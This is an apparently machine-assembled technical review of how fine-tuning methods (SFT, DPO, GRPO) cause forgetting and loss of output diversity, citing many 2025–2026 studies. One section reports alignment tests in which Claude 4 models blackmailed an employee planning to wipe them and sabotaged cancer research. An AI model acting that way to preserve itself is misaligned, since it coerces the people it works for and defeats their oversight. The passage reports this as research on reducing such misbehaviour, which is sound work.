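CapTrack counts shorter and plainer replies as forgetting. If the 12.7% average for SFT includes the WILL tests on the same terms as the others, part of it reflects a change of style that some users, such as lawyers, might welcome. Thede and colleagues make the same point about verbosity, and they note that models whose defaults changed greatly often kept the underlying ability when given a suitable prompt.

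The test of incomplete requests is harder to interpret. Thede and colleagues removed the question from long prompts by cutting the last 100 tokens, then measured how often the model attempted a response instead of refusing. After SFT, this score fell by 17.5% for Llama and 54.9% for Gemma. The drop shows a strong shift toward refusal, but the model's judgment may not have gotten worse. A helpful assistant would presumably point out that the question is missing, and a model that makes up a question and answers it is not obviously better than one that declines.

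Refusing fewer dangerous requests is easier to classify as harm. Under DPO on the legal data, scores for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1% for Llama and 1.1% for Qwen. Although DPO was the gentler method overall, it still weakened a behaviour that the original developers had deliberately trained.

Some losses shrank or disappeared when Thede and colleagues applied DPO after SFT. Llama's fall in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and the share of key information it included went from 14.1% below the original level to 4.8% above it. This suggests that the ability was still there. But Thede and colleagues warn that the behaviour may not have recovered even when the score has, since a model could include more of the expected information by padding its answers.

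Thede and colleagues tested reinforcement learning only in a smaller experiment, using GRPO to train one mid-sized model from each family on about 41,000 legal examples, with a reward model for the legal domain. Average scores fell by about 4%, close to the result for DPO. CAN and WILL changed little, but the Llama model lost noticeably more on following instructions and keeping to a format. Three models in one domain are too few to show whether this is typical of GRPO, but the results do show that reinforcement learning can leave a model's knowledge intact and still make it less reliable at following prompts.

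Alignment training can also cause no measured loss of capability. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, trained other models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and worked on one kind of failure at a time. For all ten, it found a fix that improved the target benchmarks without degrading capabilities. This result covers only the capabilities that were tested. The Qwen model in CapTrack, for example, would have passed a test limited to English knowledge and instruction following.

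### Gains in skills with little training data

InstructGPT's most striking improvements were in following kinds of instructions that were rare in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing prompts in French, as if continuing a list of exercises, but InstructGPT wrote the story. They also showed both models a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a mostly correct explanation.

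These examples come from the final InstructGPT, which had pretraining data mixed into its training. It translated French much better than the plain PPO model but still worse than GPT-3, scoring 34.3 against GPT-3's 38.9 with no examples in the prompt. So the same model could become better at following requests in French and worse at translating French into English, which makes "French" too broad a category for predicting the effects of training.

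The evidence for the gains is much weaker than the evidence for the losses. Ouyang and colleagues selected the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure it. The improvement varied across languages and even across prompts. When they made the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English but kept "groda", the Swedish word for frog.

GPT-3 could already do these tasks with more careful prompting, and it answered the question about the program correctly about half the time. InstructGPT may therefore have learned little new about French or programming. Instead, its tendency to treat a prompt as a request to fulfil carried over. Nearly all the training examples involve fulfilling a request, whatever their subject, so it makes sense that this tendency would extend to subjects few of them covered.

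The RTE scores fit this explanation reasonably well. PPO raised the zero-shot score from GPT-3's 56.3% to 70.4%. RTE has only 277 questions, but a rise of 14 points is too large to attribute to chance. The SFT model had already reached 70.0% with worked examples, so much of PPO's contribution was to make them unnecessary. The reward model's early training could also explain the rise, because its public tasks included MultiNLI, a large collection of questions of the same type.

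InstructGPT also became more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave each model six sample questions with answers and told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with plain PPO.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
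|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| PPO | 94.4% | 58.8% |

The difference between the two columns is the share of answers that were true but uninformative, such as "I have no comment". It was 20% for GPT-3, 65% for the SFT model and 36% for the PPO model. SFT made the model decline to answer much more often. The PPO model declined less often than the SFT model and also made fewer false statements. The preference data covered this improved skill only in part, because OpenAI's contractors considered truthfulness in their rankings, but mostly on requests quite unlike these trick questions.

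Better instruction following can make a model's output less toxic or more toxic, depending on the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues had GPT-3 and the PPO model complete sentences, then used an automatic classifier to score the results for toxicity from 0 to 1. When the prompt asked for respectful language, GPT-3 scored 0.233 and the PPO model scored 0.205. When it asked for maximally biased and offensive language, GPT-3 scored 0.285 and the PPO model scored 0.427.

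Some skills didn't improve at all. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions, but this didn't teach it to question them. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several explanations. GPT-3 had done the same, so training had not made this skill worse. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to challenge them.

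### Character training in unfamiliar situations

Companies now also train models to have a certain character, hoping it will guide them in situations nobody anticipated. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where this failed. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. In one scenario, the model reads company emails and learns that an employee who is about to wipe it is having an affair, which it can use to threaten him.

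Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats, but these tests gave the model tools and let it act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They also considered whether reward optimization itself had encouraged the behaviour, but further reinforcement learning reduced it in their experiments. In this case, an old behaviour had survived in situations the training data didn't cover.

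To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues collected about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well in scenarios similar to those in three tests. SFT on these transcripts lowered the average misbehaviour rate across the tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses also discussed the values at stake, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

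A much less similar data set worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, without using tools or acting on its own. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model did as well on the three tests as with 85 million tokens of the similar scenarios, and better on the broader audit. This result depended on the quality of the answers. Before training, Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

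Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Most of these experiments used SFT or document training, so they show that good behaviour can carry over to distant situations, but not that preference data alone will achieve this. Two results concern reinforcement learning. The benefits of the documents persisted when Kutasov and colleagues trained the models further with rewards for harmless behaviour. In another experiment, they added more varied background instructions and descriptions of irrelevant tools to chats containing harmful requests. Reinforcement learning on a mix that included these chats improved behaviour on the blackmail-type tests somewhat faster than training on the plain chats did.

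This kind of success is not typical. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. What the model learned earlier may explain some of the difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment training, in which models trained on documents discussing a specification of the models' intended behaviour. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

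## Why reinforcement learning disturbs old skills less than supervised fine-tuning

In CapTrack, models lost more of their old skills with SFT than with DPO or GRPO. A method may preserve old skills only because it teaches less of the new one, so a fair comparison needs models that have learned the new skill equally well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal made this comparison in *RL's Razor* and found that reinforcement learning kept old skills almost intact at levels of new skill where SFT had eroded them. Later experiments mostly agree, but researchers disagree about the cause, and in 2026 several found cases in which models also forget badly with reinforcement learning.

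### Comparing the methods at equal levels of new skill

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using the same prompts for SFT and reinforcement learning. In SFT, the model imitated written solutions. DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept only solutions with the right final answer. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They tested the model's old skills on six benchmarks: HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval (following explicit instructions) and HumanEval (programming).

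Researchers trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate, batch size and other settings, then plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its performance on the old ones. The best models form a Pareto frontier, along which doing better on the new task means doing worse on the old ones. The frontier for reinforcement learning was nearly flat, so the model could improve at the new task with almost no loss of old skills. The frontier for supervised fine-tuning sloped downward. In mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp loss of old skills, while in chemistry and tool use the losses grew steep only as the model approached high accuracy. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can, and was then tested on opening and closing drawers, showed the same difference.

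When the researchers repeated the chemistry SFT runs with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the models started from higher scores but still lost old skills as they learned new ones. The losses also don't seem to be only about answer format. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much training changed which random Wikipedia paragraphs a model represented as similar to one another, with a score of 1 meaning no change. A model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, while an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

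### KL on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs, which are practical only with a tiny network. They built a toy task called ParityMNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. Shown a digit, the network must answer with any digit of the same parity, so 2 is a correct answer to a picture of a 6. Each picture has several equally good answers, like a request to a chatbot. The network first learned this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, using 500 images from each. It then trained on parity alone while the researchers tracked its accuracy on clothing.

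One SFT version taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Another used both 0 and 4 as answers for even digits, and both 1 and 5 for odd ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer with the right parity. At a given accuracy, the three methods caused different amounts of forgetting, but when the researchers plotted forgetting against forward KL on the parity images, all the points fell on one curve. The table shows how well a quadratic curve in each candidate measure fits the forgetting in these runs, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

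| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Parameters, weighted by Fisher information from the old task | 0.58 |
| Parameters, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Output probabilities, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Internal activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Internal activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
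| Parameters, L1 distance | 0.34 |

Forward KL predicts forgetting only slightly better than reverse KL, so the direction matters much less here than measuring outputs instead of parameters. In the language models, forward KL gave a looser fit, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

They also examined an earlier claim that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the network. The apparent sparsity came from bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which very small updates are lost to rounding. With a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and the trained models performed the same.

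If KL governs forgetting, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels keep the network close to where it started. Suppose the starting network, shown a 6, gives the answer 6 a probability of 0.5, each of the other four even digits 0.1, and the odd digits 0.1 in total. The closest distribution with perfect accuracy gives the odd digits zero probability and divides the other probabilities by 0.9. Its reverse KL from the starting network is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. A network that always answers 0 is equally accurate, but its reverse KL is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. When Shenfeld and colleagues drew SFT labels from the closest distribution, which they call the oracle, the network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. SFT on the answers of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. In this toy task, then, forgetting depends more on which answers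 the network learns to give than on the algorithm used to train it.

### The theorem behind the razor

The "razor" of the title is the idea that, among all the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning prefers those closest to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of it. Suppose there are finitely many responses, the reward is either 0 or 1, and the policies (probability distributions over responses) that the model can represent form a convex family, meaning roughly that the family contains every blend of its members. Under further regularity conditions, policy gradient, the basic method behind PPO and GRPO, converges to

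π† = the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among representable policies with perfect reward

where π₀ is the starting model. No KL penalty is involved.

The proof splits training into two alternating steps. The first keeps only the rewarded responses and rescales their probabilities, which gives the perfect policy closest to the current model, just as dropping the odd digits did above. The second moves the model to the representable policy closest to that target. Repeating the two steps leads to the closest perfect policy overall.

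Real training departs from these assumptions. As Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, the set of policies a neural network can represent doesn't generally have the required geometry, so training may not end at π†. The theorem also uses reverse KL, although forward KL predicted forgetting better. Finally, the theorem requires a binary reward, but a reward model fitted to preference data gives graded scores that rarely tie, so there may be only one best response to a prompt and no set of equally good policies to choose among.

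The proof also requires completing the second step, or nearly completing it, each time. Ordinary gradient steps don't do this, even when the policy is a lookup table. For example, if the table gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two are right, the closest perfect policy keeps those two in a ratio of 5:3. But gradient ascent on the table's logits (the numbers that a softmax function turns into probabilities) raises the logit of each right answer in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the ratio grows. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, it is about 11:3. The theorem therefore describes a tendency of reinforcement learning, but doesn't guarantee where a given run will end.

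### On-policy data or negative examples

GRPO differs from SFT in two obvious ways. It trains on responses sampled from the current model (on-policy data), and it makes bad responses less likely, while SFT only makes good ones more likely. To separate their effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| | Also learns from wrong responses | Learns from correct responses only |
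|---|---|---|
| **Samples from the current model** | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| **Uses a fixed data set** | SimPO | SFT |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the model and imitates only the correct ones, so it uses no negative examples. SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, does use them, and the researchers sampled its wrong responses from a different model. 1–0 Reinforce preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT. 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, the two on-policy methods, also reached a given accuracy with much less KL. In this test, negative examples were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to protect old skills.

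CapTrack found that DPO caused much less forgetting than SFT, even though DPO, like SimPO, learns from ranked pairs. This may be because DPO's loss measures every change relative to the reference model, while SimPO's does not. The two studies also used different data and models, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

*RL's Razor* presents its test as evidence against the view that negative examples are what protect old skills, which it attributes to *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Lai and colleagues trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on seven question-answering data sets in turn. After SFT, accuracy on the science questions learned early in the sequence dropped from 95.2% to 76.1%. On MMMU, a general test of college-level questions with images, SFT lowered the score from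 52.1% to 40.1%, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 54.2%. The SFT runs used ten times the learning rate of the reinforcement learning runs, which could account for part of the gap.

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Lai and colleagues describe a broader mechanism than negative examples. They found that reinforcement learning concentrates its updates on questions the model can already answer some of the time, while questions beyond its ability contribute little. SFT trains the model to imitate an answer to every question, however different that answer is from what the model would write. The four-way test doesn't rule out this mechanism, because 1–0 Reinforce is also selective and makes no update when none of the sampled answers is correct.

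### How fresh the samples must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) test selectivity better in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They then measured the average drop on the tasks they had not trained on, which also included harder mathematics and two safety tests. The SFT data consisted only of correct responses from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

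| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Conversational ability also declined after SFT. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to GPT-4's, the Llama model's win rate fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the models never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data. So small steps alone can't explain the advantage of reinforcement learning.

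Chen and colleagues also removed parts of GRPO to see which ones limited forgetting. Leaving out the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses the raw reward instead of comparing each response with its group, learned less but forgot almost as little in most cases. This left on-policy data as the explanation for the low forgetting.

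They then varied how fresh the data was. In "Self-SFT", the starting model generated answers once, and the researchers trained it on the correct ones. This data is selective in roughly the sense Lai and colleagues describe, because it omits every question the model never answered correctly, and it approximates the oracle distribution from the toy experiment. Self-SFT still caused severe forgetting. When the researchers instead generated new answers before each pass through the data, the model matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Training on responses saved from a GRPO run worked nearly as well as GRPO itself.

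A property of the gradient suggests why stale data does harm. When every sampled response is correct, an on-policy method that imitates its own samples has an average update of

Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

since the probabilities always sum to 1. The method stops pushing once the model has solved the problem. SFT on a stored set of answers keeps making those particular answers more likely, at the expense of equally good ones. Self-SFT may thus begin near the closest solution and then move away from it. Its measured KL supports this: for the smallest Llama model trained on MMLU, the KL was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO.

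*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) also traces the difference to the data. In its analysis, reinforcement learning reinforces correct samples that already had fairly high probability under the starting model, so they interfere less with its existing knowledge. With SFT on simulated samples of this kind, the model kept more prior knowledge and still learned quickly.

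### A model with two peaks

Reinforcement learning disturbs old skills less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although theory at first seems to predict the opposite. Let π* be the ideal model, with both the old skills and the new one. SFT on samples from π* minimizes KL(π*‖π), which heavily penalizes the model for giving too little probability to any of the ideal model's responses. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(π‖π*), which lets the model concentrate on one group of good responses and drop the others, possibly including those that use old skills.

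Chen and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a simulation in which bell curves on a line stand for skills. The ideal model has a peak for old knowledge at −3 and another for the new task at 3.5. If the model being trained has one peak that starts near the old knowledge, that peak has to move away from it to learn the new task. By the time the model's overlap with the new peak has increased by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, it has lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under SFT and 0.70 under reinforcement learning. In this case, reinforcement learning causes more forgetting, as theory predicts.

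A language model can presumably do many things at once, so Chen and colleagues also gave the model two peaks: one near the old knowledge and a spare one at 0.5. SFT learns from examples at 3.5, stretches the spare peak toward them and moves probability there from the old peak, losing 0.12 of the old overlap. Reinforcement learning moves the spare peak to the new task and leaves the old one largely alone. But when they increased the spare peak's starting distance from the new task from 3 units to between 4 and 6, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting.

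Part of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the choice of target, not just the direction of the KL. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out that in a later mathematical treatment of such mixtures, the SFT objective fits only the new data, while the reinforcement learning objective fits a target that includes the old behaviour.

### Learning a teacher's style

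KL-based accounts don't explain how imitating one correct answer could make a model get a different question wrong. Liang and colleagues work out one way this can happen. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct replies to 2 + 2, but a teacher may favour one of them. SFT trains the model on that preference along with the answer, while a reward for correctness scores all three the same.

In their setup, each question is a list of numbers whose correct answer means either yes or no, and each meaning has several possible wordings. The model scores every wording and outputs the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of a part shared by all wordings with the same meaning and a part specific to the wording. For example, the shared part might favour yes by 0.5, while the specific part adds 0.8 to the best-scoring wording of "no" and only 0.1 to that of "yes". The model then answers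 "no" by a margin of 0.2, even though the shared part, which reflects its knowledge of the meaning, still favours yes.

For a given model and question, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning change the parts shared across wordings in the same direction, but they differ in how they change the wording-specific parts. If the model starts with no preference among wordings, reinforcement learning creates none, as long as it follows the exact gradient. SFT builds up a preference tied to features typical of the new task's questions, and this preference also affects old questions that share some of those features. Liang and colleagues prove that this causes errors on a perfectly learned old task when the teacher's wording preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other and the new questions are not centred on zero.

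The model trained on eight such tasks in sequence. When updates were averaged over 10,000 questions, it made no errors with reinforcement learning but always made some with SFT. The gap disappeared when the teachers had no preferences. With only 25 questions per task, the model also made errors with reinforcement learning, but fewer than with SFT at every learning rate.

The style account complements the KL account, since teaching a network to answer 0 for every even digit also teaches it a style, moving it a long way without making it more accurate. But the proof covers only one-word answers and a linear model, and the damage in that model is temporary, because the errors fall back to zero if SFT continues long enough with small steps. Real language models also begin with preferences among wordings, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those preferences, as it did in the lookup table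 with three answers.

### When lower KL does not mean less forgetting

Chen and colleagues tested the KL explanation on their own runs and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. GRPO had both the lowest KL and the smallest drops, as expected, but the pattern broke down among the SFT runs. When the smallest Qwen model was trained on MMLU, Self-SFT gave a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while SFT on the larger model's answers gave a higher KL of 9.2 but a smaller drop of 11.9 points. The same model lost only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown, despite a KL of 34.9. KL adds up over tokens, so tasks with long answers may produce high values without much change per token.

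Forcing KL down is a more direct test. In *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate 1,000 records of an AI agent fixing software. They tested the model on the new task with 89 SWE-bench problems, and on old skills with GPQA (graduate-level science), BFCL (tool use) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The table shows the number of problems solved in at least one of three attempts, and the forward KL per token on held-out records similar to the training records.

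| Training | KL | SWE-bench (of 89) | GPQA (of 198) | BFCL (of 200) | LiveCodeBench (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 |
| SFT | 0.0732 | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 0.0431 | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 |
| PG-SFT | 0.0080 | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 |
| Uniformly weaker SFT | 0.0057 | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 |
| Proximal SFT | 0.0026 | 53 | 142 | 112 | 63 |

The KL penalty cut drift by about 40% but did not help the model retain its old skills. PG-SFT, the method Li and colleagues propose, varies the strength of imitation from one agent turn to the next. It measures how much a hint revealing the agent's next action raises the probability the starting model gives to the recorded text. The larger the increase, the more strongly the model imitates that turn. Where the increase is small, the model mostly learns to reproduce the starting model's predictions.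 Uniformly weaker SFT, which applies PG-SFT's average strength to every turn, stayed slightly closer to the starting model than PG-SFT but solved nine fewer problems on the new task and ten fewer on GPQA.

Li and colleagues conclude that where a model departs from its starting behaviour matters as well as how far, which KL measures. The evidence against KL is weaker than this suggests. The average success rate on the three old tests was 61% for the untrained model, 52% for both runs with a KL above 0.04, and between 60% and 63% for the three runs with a KL below 0.01. Cutting KL by 40% didn't raise the average, but cutting it to about a ninth or less did.

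The penalty did help the second model in the study, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Plain SFT reduced its BFCL score from 102 to 48, while SFT with the penalty reduced it only to 83. But with the penalty, the model solved only 16 problems on the new task, compared with 31 after plain SFT and 18 before training. These runs show that a model can have low KL without retaining old skills well, but they all used SFT on fixed data, so they don't test reinforcement learning.

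### Where reinforcement learning forgets badly

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies chose tasks on which forgetting was unlikely. Lai and colleagues, for example, used data sets published two to seven years before their model, so its pretraining data may have included similar material. Luo and colleagues instead collected five recent visual tasks on which the models initially did poorly: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on these tasks one after another. The table compares average accuracy on the tasks, measured immediately after training on each one, with average accuracy at the end. It also gives the average on eleven general benchmarks, where the original model scored 59.5%. GSPO is a variant of GRPO.

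| Method | Just after each task | At the end | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than SFT, but after GRPO on all five tasks, the model's navigation accuracy was 15.3%, below the 20.8% it had achieved before any training. Luo and colleagues argue that a KL penalty measured only on the current task doesn't reliably prevent such losses.

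Reinforcement learning on a single task can still damage old skills. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B with GRPO on medical questions alone, until it answered 99.8% of them correctly. Its score on CountBenchQA, which asks how many objects are in a picture, fell by 67% of its original value. The model still wrote fluent, well-organized reasoning, but it counted objects that weren't there, took shortcuts and stopped checking its answers. Scores on science and mathematics rose in the same runs, so the average over all benchmarks barely moved. Kumar and colleagues deliberately report the worst of ten benchmarks, which shows how bad the damage can be but not what is typical. The largest fall after SFT on the same data was greater, at 79%.

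Kumar and colleagues also reran the toy task from *RL's Razor*. When they trained with GRPO until the network had almost mastered parity, its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. This is compatible with the original finding, which compared how much each method forgets at a given level of accuracy. But even in the setting that best supports the razor, reinforcement learning does not protect old skills if training goes far enough.

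Forgetting during reinforcement learning also depends on the model and on which parameters training can change. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) studied robot-control models that learn a series of tasks and found little forgetting when training combined on-policy reinforcement learning, a large pretrained model, and LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Removing any one of the three caused catastrophic forgetting.

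Most of these failures come from models that process images or control robots. When Kumar and colleagues trained four text-only models, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than SFT, in line with the results of Chen and colleagues and of *RL's Razor*. It is unclear whether text models are more robust or the text tasks were closer to what the models already knew. The second explanation would fit the two-peak simulation. Nearly all the reinforcement learning in these studies used rewards that a program can check, so its advantage over SFT is much less well established for reward models trained on preference data.

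## Loss of diversity and mode collapse

A model can keep its old skills and still become repetitive. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a chatbot several times for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three examples they print, a woman named Elara has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold, and a man named Liam is trying to work out why she left.

Diversity covers several properties that can change separately:

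- Variety within a prompt is how much a model's answers differ when it responds to the same prompt repeatedly.
- Variety across prompts is how much its answers to different prompts differ.
- Solution coverage is whether the model reaches a correct answer given enough attempts or, where many answers are correct, how many of them it reaches.

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few responses even though others are equally good. Reduced variety alone doesn't show mode collapse, because a model also becomes less varied when it stops giving wrong answers to an arithmetic problem. If it always gives the same right answer to a prompt, its responses to that prompt have no variety, but its pass@k is perfect.

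*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) gives an example of lost variety across prompts. Its experiments used GRPO to train a model to ask people about their preferences before helping them. The trained model asked eight users the same three questions in the same order, although the users, who included an artist, a doctor and an engineer, had completely different preferences.

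The collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are identical, is a convenient measure of variety for short answers. It equals the sum of the answers' squared probabilities, and its inverse is the effective number of answers. Two answers at 50% each give an effective number of 2, while a split of 99.3% to 0.7% gives 1.01. For longer texts, researchers usually convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the distances between pairs of embeddings.

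### Small reward gaps under a weak penalty

One cause of collapse is the objective itself. At its exact optimum, the odds between two answers are the starting odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). With β = 0.02, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, so two answers that started at 50/50 end at 99.3/0.7. A learned reward model rarely gives two good poems the same score, and a gap this small may reflect only error in the reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common, and at that setting the same gap multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

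*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict this. Its proof correctly shows that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model could produce, but that probability can be far too small to matter. A user would have to sample the 99.3/0.7 model about 100 times to have an even chance of seeing the second answer.

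A program that checks answers often gives different correct answers exactly the same reward. If the reference model writes one valid proof 15 times as often as another and both earn the same reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty also writes it 15 times as often, however weak the penalty.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference model, while another has a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at the optimum when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The higher-reward answer is more likely only when β is below that value.

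### Raters who prefer typical text

The preference data can add a bias of its own. Zhang and colleagues argue that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters favour conventional answers even when the alternatives are as good. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real quality of a response and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

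π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp( r_true(y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates the differences between the reference model's probabilities. Suppose three equally good jokes have starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is 0.1. With β = 0.1, γ is 2 and the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With β = 0.02, γ is 6 and the first joke's probability rises to 0.95.

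To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still found the more typical response more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base.

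These estimates are strong evidence that typical text gets higher ratings, but some of those ratings may be deserved. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, so they can't be used directly in the formula for whole responses. Raters' taste can't be the only cause of lost variety, since models also lose variety when a program computes the reward.

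### Early leads that training amplifies

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the pass/fail case by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer, across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which was more likely under the starting model. The exact optimum would have kept both numbers in their original ratio, with 1 still more likely, so the path that training took must also have affected the result.

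Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze that route. They consider a model that chooses among outcomes with probabilities p, and follow the exact gradient of expected reward. Let a_i be the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the current average. Then

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

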